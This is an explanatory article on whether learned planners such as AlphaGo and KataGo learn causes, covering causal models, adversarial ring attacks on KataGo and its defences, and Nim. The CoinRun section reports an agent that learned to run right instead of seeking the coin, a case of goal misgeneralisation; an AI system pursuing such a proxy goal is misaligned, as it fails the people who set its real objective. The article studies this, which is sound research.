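# Do learned planning systems represent causes, and how reliable are they outside their training domain?

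## Planning, causal models and changed conditions

A learned planning system is a computer program that learns from data and chooses its actions by comparing possible futures. The best-known example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Researchers have since applied related methods to video games, route-finding, medical treatment, driving and robotics. Some of these systems search explicitly, trying out sequences of actions in a simulation before acting. In others, any comparison of futures happens inside a neural network, and researchers have to examine the network to find it.

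Researchers often ask whether a planning system that predicts well has learned causes or only correlations, and how reliable its decisions are when conditions differ from those in its training data. The questions are connected because a correlation that held throughout training can disappear when conditions change, while the effect of a cause more often persists. But a bad decision can come from any part of a planning system. The system may mispredict what an action does, misjudge how good the resulting situation is, or fail to reach the right option in its search.

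### The parts of a planner

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. A state is the full situation at one moment. In Go, this is roughly the stones on the board and whose turn it is. An action is one of the choices open to the agent. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in a given situation, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for every action. Because a robot's camera shows only part of a room, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy that depends on the agent's task and everything it has observed and done so far. In Go, both players see the whole board, so a policy needs little more than the current state.

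A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. In a board game, this amounts to the chance of winning. When rewards arrive along the way, it is the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and γ is a discount, no greater than 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. AlphaGo, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), used policy networks to select moves and separate value networks to evaluate positions.

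A transition model, written p(s′ | s, a), predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and an action a. Programmers can supply the model, or the system can learn it. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that plays chess and shogi as well as Go, uses the game's true rules throughout its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which replaces those rules with a model it learns.

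Zhu uses "world model" more loosely, for any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. The term covers both a network trained only on videos to predict the next frame and a network that predicts how the environment will respond to a particular action. Only the second kind of prediction can guide an agent's choice of action, so it is useful to check which kind an author means.

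A policy can be strong without planning. Halina (2021) notes in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, a philosophical study of AlphaGo, that AlphaGo's policy network alone won 85% of its games against Pachi, an established Go program. Search lets the system check the policy's initial choice of move.

### Monte Carlo tree search

A Go position allows about 250 moves, each with its own replies, so no program can examine every line of play. Monte Carlo tree search runs hundreds of short simulations, mostly along branches that look promising, and uses them to build a tree whose nodes are positions and whose branches are moves. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of versions that use neural networks, divides each simulation into four phases.

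1. Selection starts at the current position and follows branches downward until it comes to the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion adds a new position there, with a branch for each possible move. In the AlphaZero family, the policy network attaches a prior probability to each branch.
3. Evaluation estimates how good the new position is. AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game played to the end; MuZero relies on its network alone.
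4. Backup carries the estimate up to the starting position and updates the average value and the visit count of every branch on the way.

Schrittwieser and colleagues count three stages, because their program evaluates a position in the same step that adds it. At every node, selection takes the move with the highest score under this formula:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations through move a, and P(a) is the policy's prior for that move. N(a) counts the visits to a, and N counts the visits to all moves from that node. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly with N, as 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652). The first term is higher for moves that have done well, and the rest of the formula is higher for moves with a high prior and few visits. An older rule, UCT, also balanced wins against visit counts but had no learned prior.

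In this invented example, a position has three moves, A, B and C, and the policy gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The values stand in for the value network's outputs and run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win) for the player about to move. An untried move starts with an average value of 0.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken | Value returned | New average of that move |
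|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (tie, broken by prior) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.13 | A | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.18 | A | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.22 | B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.08 | 0.25 | B | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.28 | B | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The policy ranks move A above move B, and the first simulation of A gives a good result. The second and third simulations reach positions after the opponent's replies, and these turn out badly. They lower A's average so much that B overtakes A by the fourth simulation. Simulations four through seven all go to B, which then leads by four visits to three. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the most-visited move rather than the one with the highest average because, as Halina explains, visit counts are less sensitive to outliers.

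The search has not yet tried move C. If the averages for A and B stay the same, it will first try C after about 35 simulations. If the policy had given C a prior of 0.01, the search would not have tried it in 800 simulations, the number MuZero uses for each move in board games. It would then have missed C even if C were the winning move, because search can correct the policy's estimate of a move only by trying that move.

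The other parts can also fail without the arithmetic of the search revealing the error. A value network that overrates the positions after B would produce exactly this table, and so would a transition model that leaves out the opponent's best answer to B.

### The barometer and the storm

A storm often follows a fall in a barometer's needle, so the needle is useful for predicting storms, but pushing it down won't cause one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* uses this example to show how a regularity can be spurious, since a drop in air pressure causes both the needle's fall and the storm. Air pressure is a confounder here, which means a common cause that makes two variables correlate without either causing the other.

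A causal model is a description of which variables influence which, from which one can compute the effect of changing any of them. One way to write it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) sets out, gives each variable an equation with the effect on the left and its direct causes on the right:

Needle = f(Pressure)

Storm = g(Pressure)

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the model, it replaces the equation for that variable and leaves every other equation unchanged. Pushing the needle down, written do(Needle = low), replaces the first line with "Needle = low". The second line does not include the needle variable, so the chance of a storm stays the same. P(storm | Needle = low) is high, while P(storm | do(Needle = low)) equals P(storm).

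We cannot always distinguish these two quantities by observation alone. A world in which needles caused storms could produce the same joint record of needles and storms. As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, the joint distribution of two variables does not generally determine the direction of causation between them.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who shaped much of this framework, sorts causal questions into three levels. Association is about what one observation indicates about another, such as how likely a storm is when a barometer's needle is low. Intervention is about what an action would bring about, such as how likely a storm would be if someone pushed the needle down. A counterfactual is about what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known, such as whether last night's storm would still have come if someone had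 held up the needle, which in fact fell. A full causal model contains enough to answer all three kinds of question, whereas a statistical fit to observations is only guaranteed to answer questions of association.

### Why a transition model is only partly causal

A transition model p(s′ | s, a) describes what follows if the agent takes action a. An accurate model is therefore causal in the sense that it predicts the effects of the agent's interventions, but it need not describe how other variables in the environment influence one another.

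A gas grill example in *Causal Models* illustrates this. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the knob on high and the igniter pressed, the meat comes out well done. Suppose an agent can turn the knob, press the igniter and put the meat on. It could learn a transition model that predicts the state of the meat directly from those actions, without representing the flame, and every prediction it made in training would be right. Then somebody sets the flame directly to low, say with kerosene and a match. The meat comes out rare, but the model still predicts well-done meat because the knob is on high and the agent has learned only what its actions do under the usual arrangement, not why they do it.

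A worse problem arises when the training data record someone else's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a hypothetical experimenter who looks at the air pressure and then freely decides to set the barometer dial to match. Although the experimenter sets the dial deliberately, low settings still go with storms. A transition model fitted to these records would predict that turning the dial down brings bad weather, so a planner with the goal of producing rain would turn it down. Hospital records carry the same risk because doctors choose treatments after looking at the patient.

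Randomised trials avoid confounding by assigning the drug at random, so the factors that normally influence the choice of treatment don't affect who gets it. An agent that gathers its own data and sometimes acts at random gets part of this benefit. Confounding is also easier to remove if the recorded state includes everything the decision-maker saw, because the analyst can then compare cases where the decision-maker had the same information. Programs that learn Go by playing against themselves have both advantages, because they generate their own games, and the position and its history contain everything relevant to the rules. Systems that learn from the recorded decisions of drivers or doctors have neither advantage by default.

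### Changed conditions and the moved coin

A system's training domain is the range of situations and rules that its training data came from. A distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the conditions of use. Richens and Everitt model many such shifts as interventions on the process that generates the data, such as moving an object in a game or adding noise to an input. They mention exceptions, including new variables entering the environment and bias in how the data were selected. Modelling shifts as interventions connects the question of whether planning systems represent causes with the question of how reliable they are outside their training domain. Richens and Everitt's proof that sufficiently adaptable agents must have learned an approximate causal model depends on this approach.

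One common way for a system to fail under a shift is to rely on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the right action in training but does not cause the outcome. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent started each level on the left, had to dodge enemies and obstacles, and earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

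The researchers then put the coin at random places within the agent's reach. The agent ran and jumped as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a separate study that used the same training method, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Because the two rates are so close, the trained agent seems to have got coins by bumping into them on its way. *CoinRun* suggests that the small gap may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

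Touching the coin causes the reward, whereas the right-hand wall was only where the coin always sat in training. "Go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so the rewards could not favour the intended rule over the other. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved generalisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level coped with coins anywhere in it. A little well-chosen variation therefore helped a lot in CoinRun, but the researchers knew which variation to add.

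This agent was not an explicit planner. Its network goes from the current picture to an action in one pass, without a transition model or search. Planning alone would not have fixed its behaviour. The training method also produces a value function, which Langosco and colleagues examined on 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimated value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. A tree search using this value function would have steered its simulations towards the wall, and a perfect transition model would only have made the agent better at reaching the wall.

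### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers can study what a system has learned by observing its behaviour under changed conditions, examining its internal activity, or altering that activity and checking whether its decisions change accordingly.

Behavioural tests show whether a system can handle a given change, and a well-chosen test can also separate rival explanations. The moved-coin result fits both "go right" and "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through it to the right, even though the value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The policy and the value function had learned different spurious cues, which a score on the original test could not have shown. Even so, a handful of successes cannot prove that a system holds a causal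 model, because different internal mechanisms can produce the same actions on every test so far and different actions on the next one.

It is also hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a failing agent is pursuing the wrong goal or no goal at all. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal criterion that compares how likely a goal-seeking agent and an arbitrary fixed policy would be to produce the observed path. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and it becomes intractable in larger environments.

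Researchers usually read a network's internal activity by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the activity as input and predicts a chosen quantity, such as whether a particular square on a board is occupied. If the probe succeeds on positions it was not trained on, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe can also compute the quantity from raw input still passing through the network, so researchers keep probes simple and run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

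Attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that an output is most sensitive to, have similar limits. On CoinRun, these maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Langosco and colleagues concluded only that the wall appeared to matter more, so the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

Information that a probe finds in a network's activity may predict the network's decision without influencing it, just as a barometer reading predicts a storm without causing it. To test for influence, a researcher overwrites part of the activity, for example so that an occupied square registers as empty, lets the rest of the network run, and checks whether the chosen move changes as it should if the square were empty. If it does, the activity influences the decision, at least for the positions tested. However, an edit may change more than the researcher intended, or create a pattern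 of activity that never arises in normal running. A null result is weak evidence, because the network may carry the same information elsewhere. Even a clean success only shows a link between the network's internal representation and its decisions. Only a test in the changed environment can show whether that representation matches the causes at work outside the network, or will still match them once the rules change.

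## Go programs under changed rules and against a targeted opponent

AlphaGo's programmers supplied the rules of Go, and its search used them as an exact simulator that returns the next position after any move and the winner at the end of a game. AlphaGo learned only its policy and value networks. If such a program plays badly, the cause cannot be a wrong prediction of what a move does to the board, so Go is useful for studying errors in the other parts of a planner.

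### What AlphaGo started with and what it learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins. White moves second and receives a fixed number of points, called komi, as compensation.

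AlphaGo's networks received some of these concepts ready-made. According to Halina, the policy network's input was a stack of 48 grids, each 19 × 19. Some grids marked the colour of the stones, and others gave the number of liberties or how many of its own stones the program would lose by playing at a given point.

The developers first trained the policy network on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong human players, until it predicted the human's next move 56% of the time. They then had it play millions of games against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it towards the moves that won. They trained the value network on 30 million positions from these self-played games, each from a different game. When they instead used many positions from each game, the network memorised who had won particular games and did poorly on new ones, because successive positions in a game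 differ by about one stone and share the same winner.

AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned without human games, starting from random play and the rules of Go. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its search still used the exact rules.

### Variants that people pick up at once

The cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman argued in 2017 that AlphaGo could not successfully play variants of Go that human players adapt to easily. Halina takes up their argument and gives two examples. Tibetan Go awards extra points to a player who occupies all four corners of the board. In bangneki, a Korean variant, the loser pays a fixed wager for every ten points they lose by.

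Halina argues that AlphaGo plans flexibly, but only within the standard game. Its search can evaluate moves it never tried in training, but both networks that guide the search are fitted to 19 × 19 Go under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. Halina extends the argument to AlphaZero. Its developers call it general because the same training method works for Go, chess and shogi, but a network trained on one of these games is no use in another.

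Neither variant changes what a move does to the stones. A programmer could add Tibetan Go's corner bonus to the simulator in a few lines, and the search would then score finished games correctly. AlphaGo's fast simulated games would include the bonus, although their moves would come from a policy trained on ordinary Go. The value network would still estimate the chance of winning under the old scoring. Bangneki changes the goal. A network that estimates only the chance of winning gives the same value to a certain win by one point and a certain win by fifty, although the larger win pays far more.

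These variants therefore show a limit in AlphaGo's evaluation rather than in its model of what moves do. Halina argues from the program's design, not from test matches, so it is hard to know how badly AlphaGo would have played. It might still have won most of its bangneki games but earned less than it could have.

### A program that takes the rules as input

KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019, is the best reply to this argument. It learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero does, but it trains on many versions of the game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues describe these variations in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Each training game uses a random combination of rules for scoring, for repeated positions and for whether players may capture their own stones. Komi varies around an average of 7 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 95%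 of games use a komi between 5 and 9. Board sizes range from 7 × 7 to 19 × 19. The network receives the rule settings as part of its input, so it can evaluate the same stones differently under different rules.

KataGo can thus adapt to a change of rules without retraining, which AlphaGo could not do. It also seems to play strongly after the change. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) cites Wu's view that 8 × 8 Go is tentatively solved, with KataGo finding most of the best opening lines.

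However, the designers chose in advance what could vary. No setting describes a corner bonus, so KataGo's evaluation doesn't account for the one in Tibetan Go, just as AlphaGo's didn't. Bangneki would probably be easier to add because KataGo also predicts the final score, and a programmer could give that prediction more weight. As with the coin in CoinRun, variation in training helps with the kinds of change that the designers included.

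KataGo also has weaknesses under rules it was trained on. Wang and colleagues found the first of these by training a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a simple rule set for computer Go that was at least as common in KataGo's training as any other. Under these rules, players don't agree to remove hopeless stones at the end, so a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, then passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead.

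In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86. KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional features for human-style play. Both facts count against some observers' suggestion that it was following the human custom of treating the scattered stones as dead.

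A little search removed this weakness. The adversary won all 160 games in one set against KataGo without search, about 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits (roughly, simulations of the tree search) per move, and almost none at 32 or more visits. This is probably because a game ends after two passes, so even a small search can reach the end and use the true result under the rules instead of the network's estimate. Search helps much less against the next weakness the researchers found, which lies further from the end of the game.

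### How Wang and colleagues trained the adversary

After finding the passing weakness, Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could pass only when passing could no longer change the result. The first adversary then lost every game. The researchers then trained a new, randomly initialised network against the patched program.

Their method resembles AlphaZero's, with two changes. First, the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and it learns only from its own moves. Second, its tree search works as usual on the adversary's turns, but on KataGo's turns it draws a move from KataGo's policy network. The search therefore looks for moves that work against this particular opponent, even if they would fail against a better reply. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

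An adversary that loses every game learns little, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo without search. Whenever it won often enough, they gave it a stronger opponent. The last opponent was the strongest network of the time, using 131,072 search visits per move. The adversary had a much smaller network and used only 600 visits per move. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about 1 million games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

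The adversary is a bad Go player by ordinary standards. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server, which ranked it around 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, himself a novice, beat it as both Black and White.

### The ring of stones

The adversary wins by capturing a group that loops around and connects to itself. The diagram shows an invented, much simplified example. X marks KataGo's stones, O marks the adversary's, and a dot marks an empty point.

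```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O O O X O
O X O O . X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

The ring of X stones has one liberty left, the dot inside it. If O plays there, it captures all sixteen X stones. If X plays there first, it captures the eight O stones inside and the ring is safe. In real games the ring is larger and less regular, and KataGo usually has many turns to save it.

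Wang and colleagues describe a typical game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the adversary began to build a small group that looked dead by normal standards, and KataGo surrounded it, forming the ring. From move 74, the adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most games that KataGo lost this way, its estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed shortly before the capture, often only one move before.

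### What more search can and cannot fix

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary on KataGo without the passing patch. They estimate that this version plays at a superhuman level with more than 128 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

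At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps KataGo, and the researchers checked that the attacker's win rate did not fall simply because KataGo formed fewer rings. They took ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 5,000 visits it chose a winning move in two of the ten positions, and with 500,000 visits it did so in eight.

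The adversary had partly adapted to deeper search, though. In games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, an earlier version of the adversary captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. Against KataGo with ten million visits, the final version captured it an average of 8.4 moves after that point. The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

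A gap of two moves matters because a simulation that stops before the capture returns the value network's estimate, which is close to a certain win for KataGo. Only a simulation that follows the right line to the capture lowers the average. If ten moves looked worth trying at each of eight steps, there would be 100 million eight-move lines, ten times the largest budget in the table. Real search is far more selective, but it selects moves using the same networks that evaluate the ring incorrectly.

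### A human attacker and other programs

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but without further training it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still simulated KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's.

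Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on an online server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap that a human professional would expect to be enough to beat anybody. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they were set to 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since repeated the attack on KataGo and several other programs.

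Pelrine won by playing from a general plan, so the weakness must cover a broad class of positions. An adversary with access to KataGo's network might have found only a few freak sequences of moves that make it miscalculate, much as tiny changes to pixels can make an image classifier fail, but a person could not reproduce such sequences from a general plan. Programs with separately trained networks share the weakness.

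### Inside KataGo's network

To see where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and left a gap in the other. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (separate grids of values within a layer) differed sharply.

They also ran the ring position through a later KataGo network that had trained on such positions. It differed from the original network in a similar pattern at layer 26. Training against the attack and breaking the ring changed the same few channels in similar ways, which suggests that these channels contribute to the error. This evidence is correlational. A stronger test would be to overwrite those channels in the original network and check whether its estimate for the ring position becomes accurate.

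### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer networks, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

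Tseng and colleagues studied this defence over a longer period and added two of their own. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives the adversary's win rate and the number of visits the defended program used, with the May 2023 result from Wang and colleagues for comparison.

| Defended program | Earlier adversary | Fresh adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
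| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 |

In every row, the defender used at least as many visits against the fresh adversaries as against the others, so weaker search does not explain the fresh adversaries' higher win rates.

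The May 2024 network had trained on examples of two earlier attacks Tseng and colleagues had developed against the December 2023 network. One was another ring attack, which at 4,096 visits won 65% of games against the December 2023 network but only 3% against the May 2024 network. The adversary that then beat the May 2024 network built a larger, more elongated ring. It took only 293 GPU-days of extra training, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo. In May 2024, KataGo's developers also began to release larger, stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack, so their results apply to KataGo as it stood in mid-2024.

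For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. After nine rounds, the final KataGo was only slightly weaker at ordinary Go and beat all the adversaries it had trained against. The defence made successful attacks harder to find, but not rare. A tenth adversary, trained with 26% as much computing power as the defended program, beat it in most games at 4,096 visits. Two other new adversaries won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

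The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and spreads it across the board layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits per move and won two of three games against professionals.

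The original adversary had never played the transformer program but still won 2.5% of games against it, and a further-trained version won 78%. The transformer program also became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it grew stronger in training. Convolution is therefore not the only cause of the vulnerability, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They think the more likely cause is self-play, in which a program's only opponent has the same strengths and makes the same mistakes as it does.

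One attack on the December 2023 network, the "gift attack", did not involve a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one in return. The superko rule forbids that capture because it would recreate an earlier board position, and an adversary group that had seemed dead comes back to life. The adversary won 91% of games with this attack when KataGo used 512 visits, but far fewer when KataGo searched more.

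KataGo trained under the superko rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule makes illegal. Its search would never play the forbidden capture. But its networks had not learned to account for the ban a few moves ahead, before KataGo gave the stones away.

### Where the fault lies

All of these failures probably come from the learned parts of the program. KataGo's search applies the rules exactly, so it correctly removes a captured ring once a simulation reaches the capture. Before that point, the program relies on its value network to judge whether the ring is safe and on its policy network to choose which moves to examine. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% in games it lost, which shows that the value network was badly wrong. The policy network probably contributes too, since the search will hardly examine a move with a low prior, even if that move would save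 the ring.

Win rates don't show exactly how much the policy network and the value network each contribute to the failures, and the two are linked in training. KataGo's policy network learns to imitate the results of its own searches, which rely on the value network. The value network learns from the results of games played using both networks. Wu notes that ring-shaped groups are normally very rare, so self-play offers few chances to correct either network. AlphaZero-style programs can also have trouble learning Nim, in which players take objects from heaps, so having the exact rules does not guarantee good evaluation even in a simple game.

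Wang and colleagues accept that nobody can play Go perfectly and that every program must have some losing positions. Finding this weakness also took a dedicated training run, and enthusiasts and professionals had not exploited it in about three years of using KataGo. Against ordinary opponents, the program is as reliable as its reputation suggests. But its mistakes against the targeted opponent are ones that a weak amateur can avoid, which is odd for a program that outplays every professional. Its average performance was a poor guide to its performance against an opponent looking for mistakes.

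### What this reveals about causal understanding

In these games, KataGo played with rules, a board and a komi it had trained with, and only the opponent's way of choosing moves was new. The opponent is part of KataGo's environment, so replacing it is an intervention in Richens and Everitt's sense. Self-play protects a program from confounding, but it covers only the positions that the program's own style of play tends to produce.

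The immediate cause of a group's capture in Go is the loss of its last liberty. The group's shape matters only through its effect on the liberties and on the moves available to each side. KataGo's evaluation does not consistently reflect this. After training against one kind of ring, KataGo can defend that kind and still lose to another with a different arrangement of stones inside. Tseng and colleagues note that these arrangements have little effect on correct play, and that a person who can beat one version of the attack can almost certainly beat them all. The networks seem to have learned patterns that went with safety in self-play, and corrections for particular rings, rather than a general way to work out whether a group can escape capture.

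That evidence applies to the networks but not to the whole program. Within the reach of its search, KataGo can work out exactly what would follow from playing at a given point, which means it correctly predicts the effect of an intervention. But its programmers supplied the part that makes this possible, so this ability is not evidence that KataGo has learned causes. The attacks could also succeed against a network that represents liberties and captures accurately in most positions and goes wrong only when a group forms a loop. To find out whether KataGo's network is like this or relies on a looser collection of patterns, researchers would have to edit its representation of a group's liberties and see whether its estimate of the group's safety changes as the rules require.

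## Nim, a simple game that AlphaZero-style programs fail to learn

KataGo's losses to ring attacks come from positions that rarely arise in its self-play. In Nim, a much simpler game, the same style of training can produce networks that misevaluate ordinary positions. As in Go, the program has the exact rules, so it can compute the position each move leads to. Nim also has a complete mathematical solution, so researchers can check the networks' evaluations against the correct answers.

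### The winning rule

Two players face several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find out who is winning, write the size of each heap in binary and add up the columns without carrying. The result is called the nim-sum. If it is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, the player to move can win. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the calculation is:

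```
3    0 1 1
4    1 0 0
5    1 0 1
     -----
2    0 1 0
```

The nim-sum is 2, so the player to move can win by making every column add up to zero. Reducing the heap of 3 to 1 does this. It is the only winning move, because cancelling the 2 with another heap would mean raising the 4 to 6 or the 5 to 7.

The rule works because a move changes exactly one heap, and therefore at least one column, so a player who faces a nim-sum of zero has to leave a nonzero one. A player who faces a nonzero sum can always return it to zero by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost nonzero column and changing its digits so that every column cancels. The move is legal because that 1 becomes a 0, which makes the heap smaller. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who keeps restoring zero eventually takes the last counter.

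### Parity and the hidden heap

Each column of the nim-sum depends on parity, meaning whether the column has an odd or even number of 1s. Changing any one digit in a column flips its parity, however many other digits there are.

Suppose one of three heaps is hidden and is equally likely to hold any number of counters from 0 to 7. If the visible heaps are 4 and 5, the player to move is losing only if the hidden heap holds 1. If they are 3 and 4, it must hold 7. For any two visible heaps of up to seven counters, exactly one of the eight hidden sizes puts the player to move in a losing position. The chance of a losing position is therefore always one in eight, so the visible heaps give no information about who is winning.

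In chess and Go, a player who is ahead on the visible part of the board is usually more likely to be ahead overall, so a neural network can learn to evaluate positions by picking up partial clues and gradually combining them. Parity has no such clues. Real Nim boards can have a few, because their heaps have different maximum sizes. For example, if the hidden heap can hold at most one counter and the visible heaps have a nim-sum of 5, the player to move must be winning.

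### Adding heaps

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim boards of three sizes. The smallest had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the second added a heap of 11, and the third added another of 13. They encoded each board as a string with a 1 for each counter still present, a 0 for each one removed and a −1 between heaps. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input one item at a time and retains a memory of earlier items, because it can in principle track parity. The LSTM's output fed a policy head and a value head.

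The program learned by playing against itself, using 50, 60 or 100 search simulations per move depending on board size. Zhou and Riis then compared the networks' judgements with the nim-sum. They counted the value network as correct if it gave a positive value to a winning position or a negative value to a losing one. The last column, calculated from the nim-sum rule, gives the score a network would get by calling every position a win for the player to move.

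| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "win" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | above 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

The policy network followed the same trend. With five heaps, its top choice was a winning move far more often than a random choice would be, but with seven heaps it was hardly better than chance.

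Zhou and Riis treat 50% as the level of random guessing, which is fair for a network whose outputs are positive or negative at random. But a network that always predicts a win would score higher, because most Nim positions are wins for the player to move. The 90% score on five heaps is therefore weaker evidence of learning than it looks. The policy results are more informative because a network can't do well on them by always giving the same answer.

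### Champions and experts

The program kept improving against its own earlier versions while many of its judgements remained poor. Its rating rose quickly on five heaps, more slowly on six, and levelled off on seven after about 420 rounds of training. To describe this gap, Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach.

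They illustrate the difference between a champion and an expert with a board that has one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The first player can win by removing the heap of 2. Every later move must take a whole heap of 1, so the player needs no further skill. A program could become a champion by memorising that opening move. To be an expert, it would also have to handle positions where the heap of 2 remains but some of the heaps of 1 are gone. It should then take both counters from the heap of 2 if the number of 1s is even and only one if it is odd, which requires solving the parity problem.

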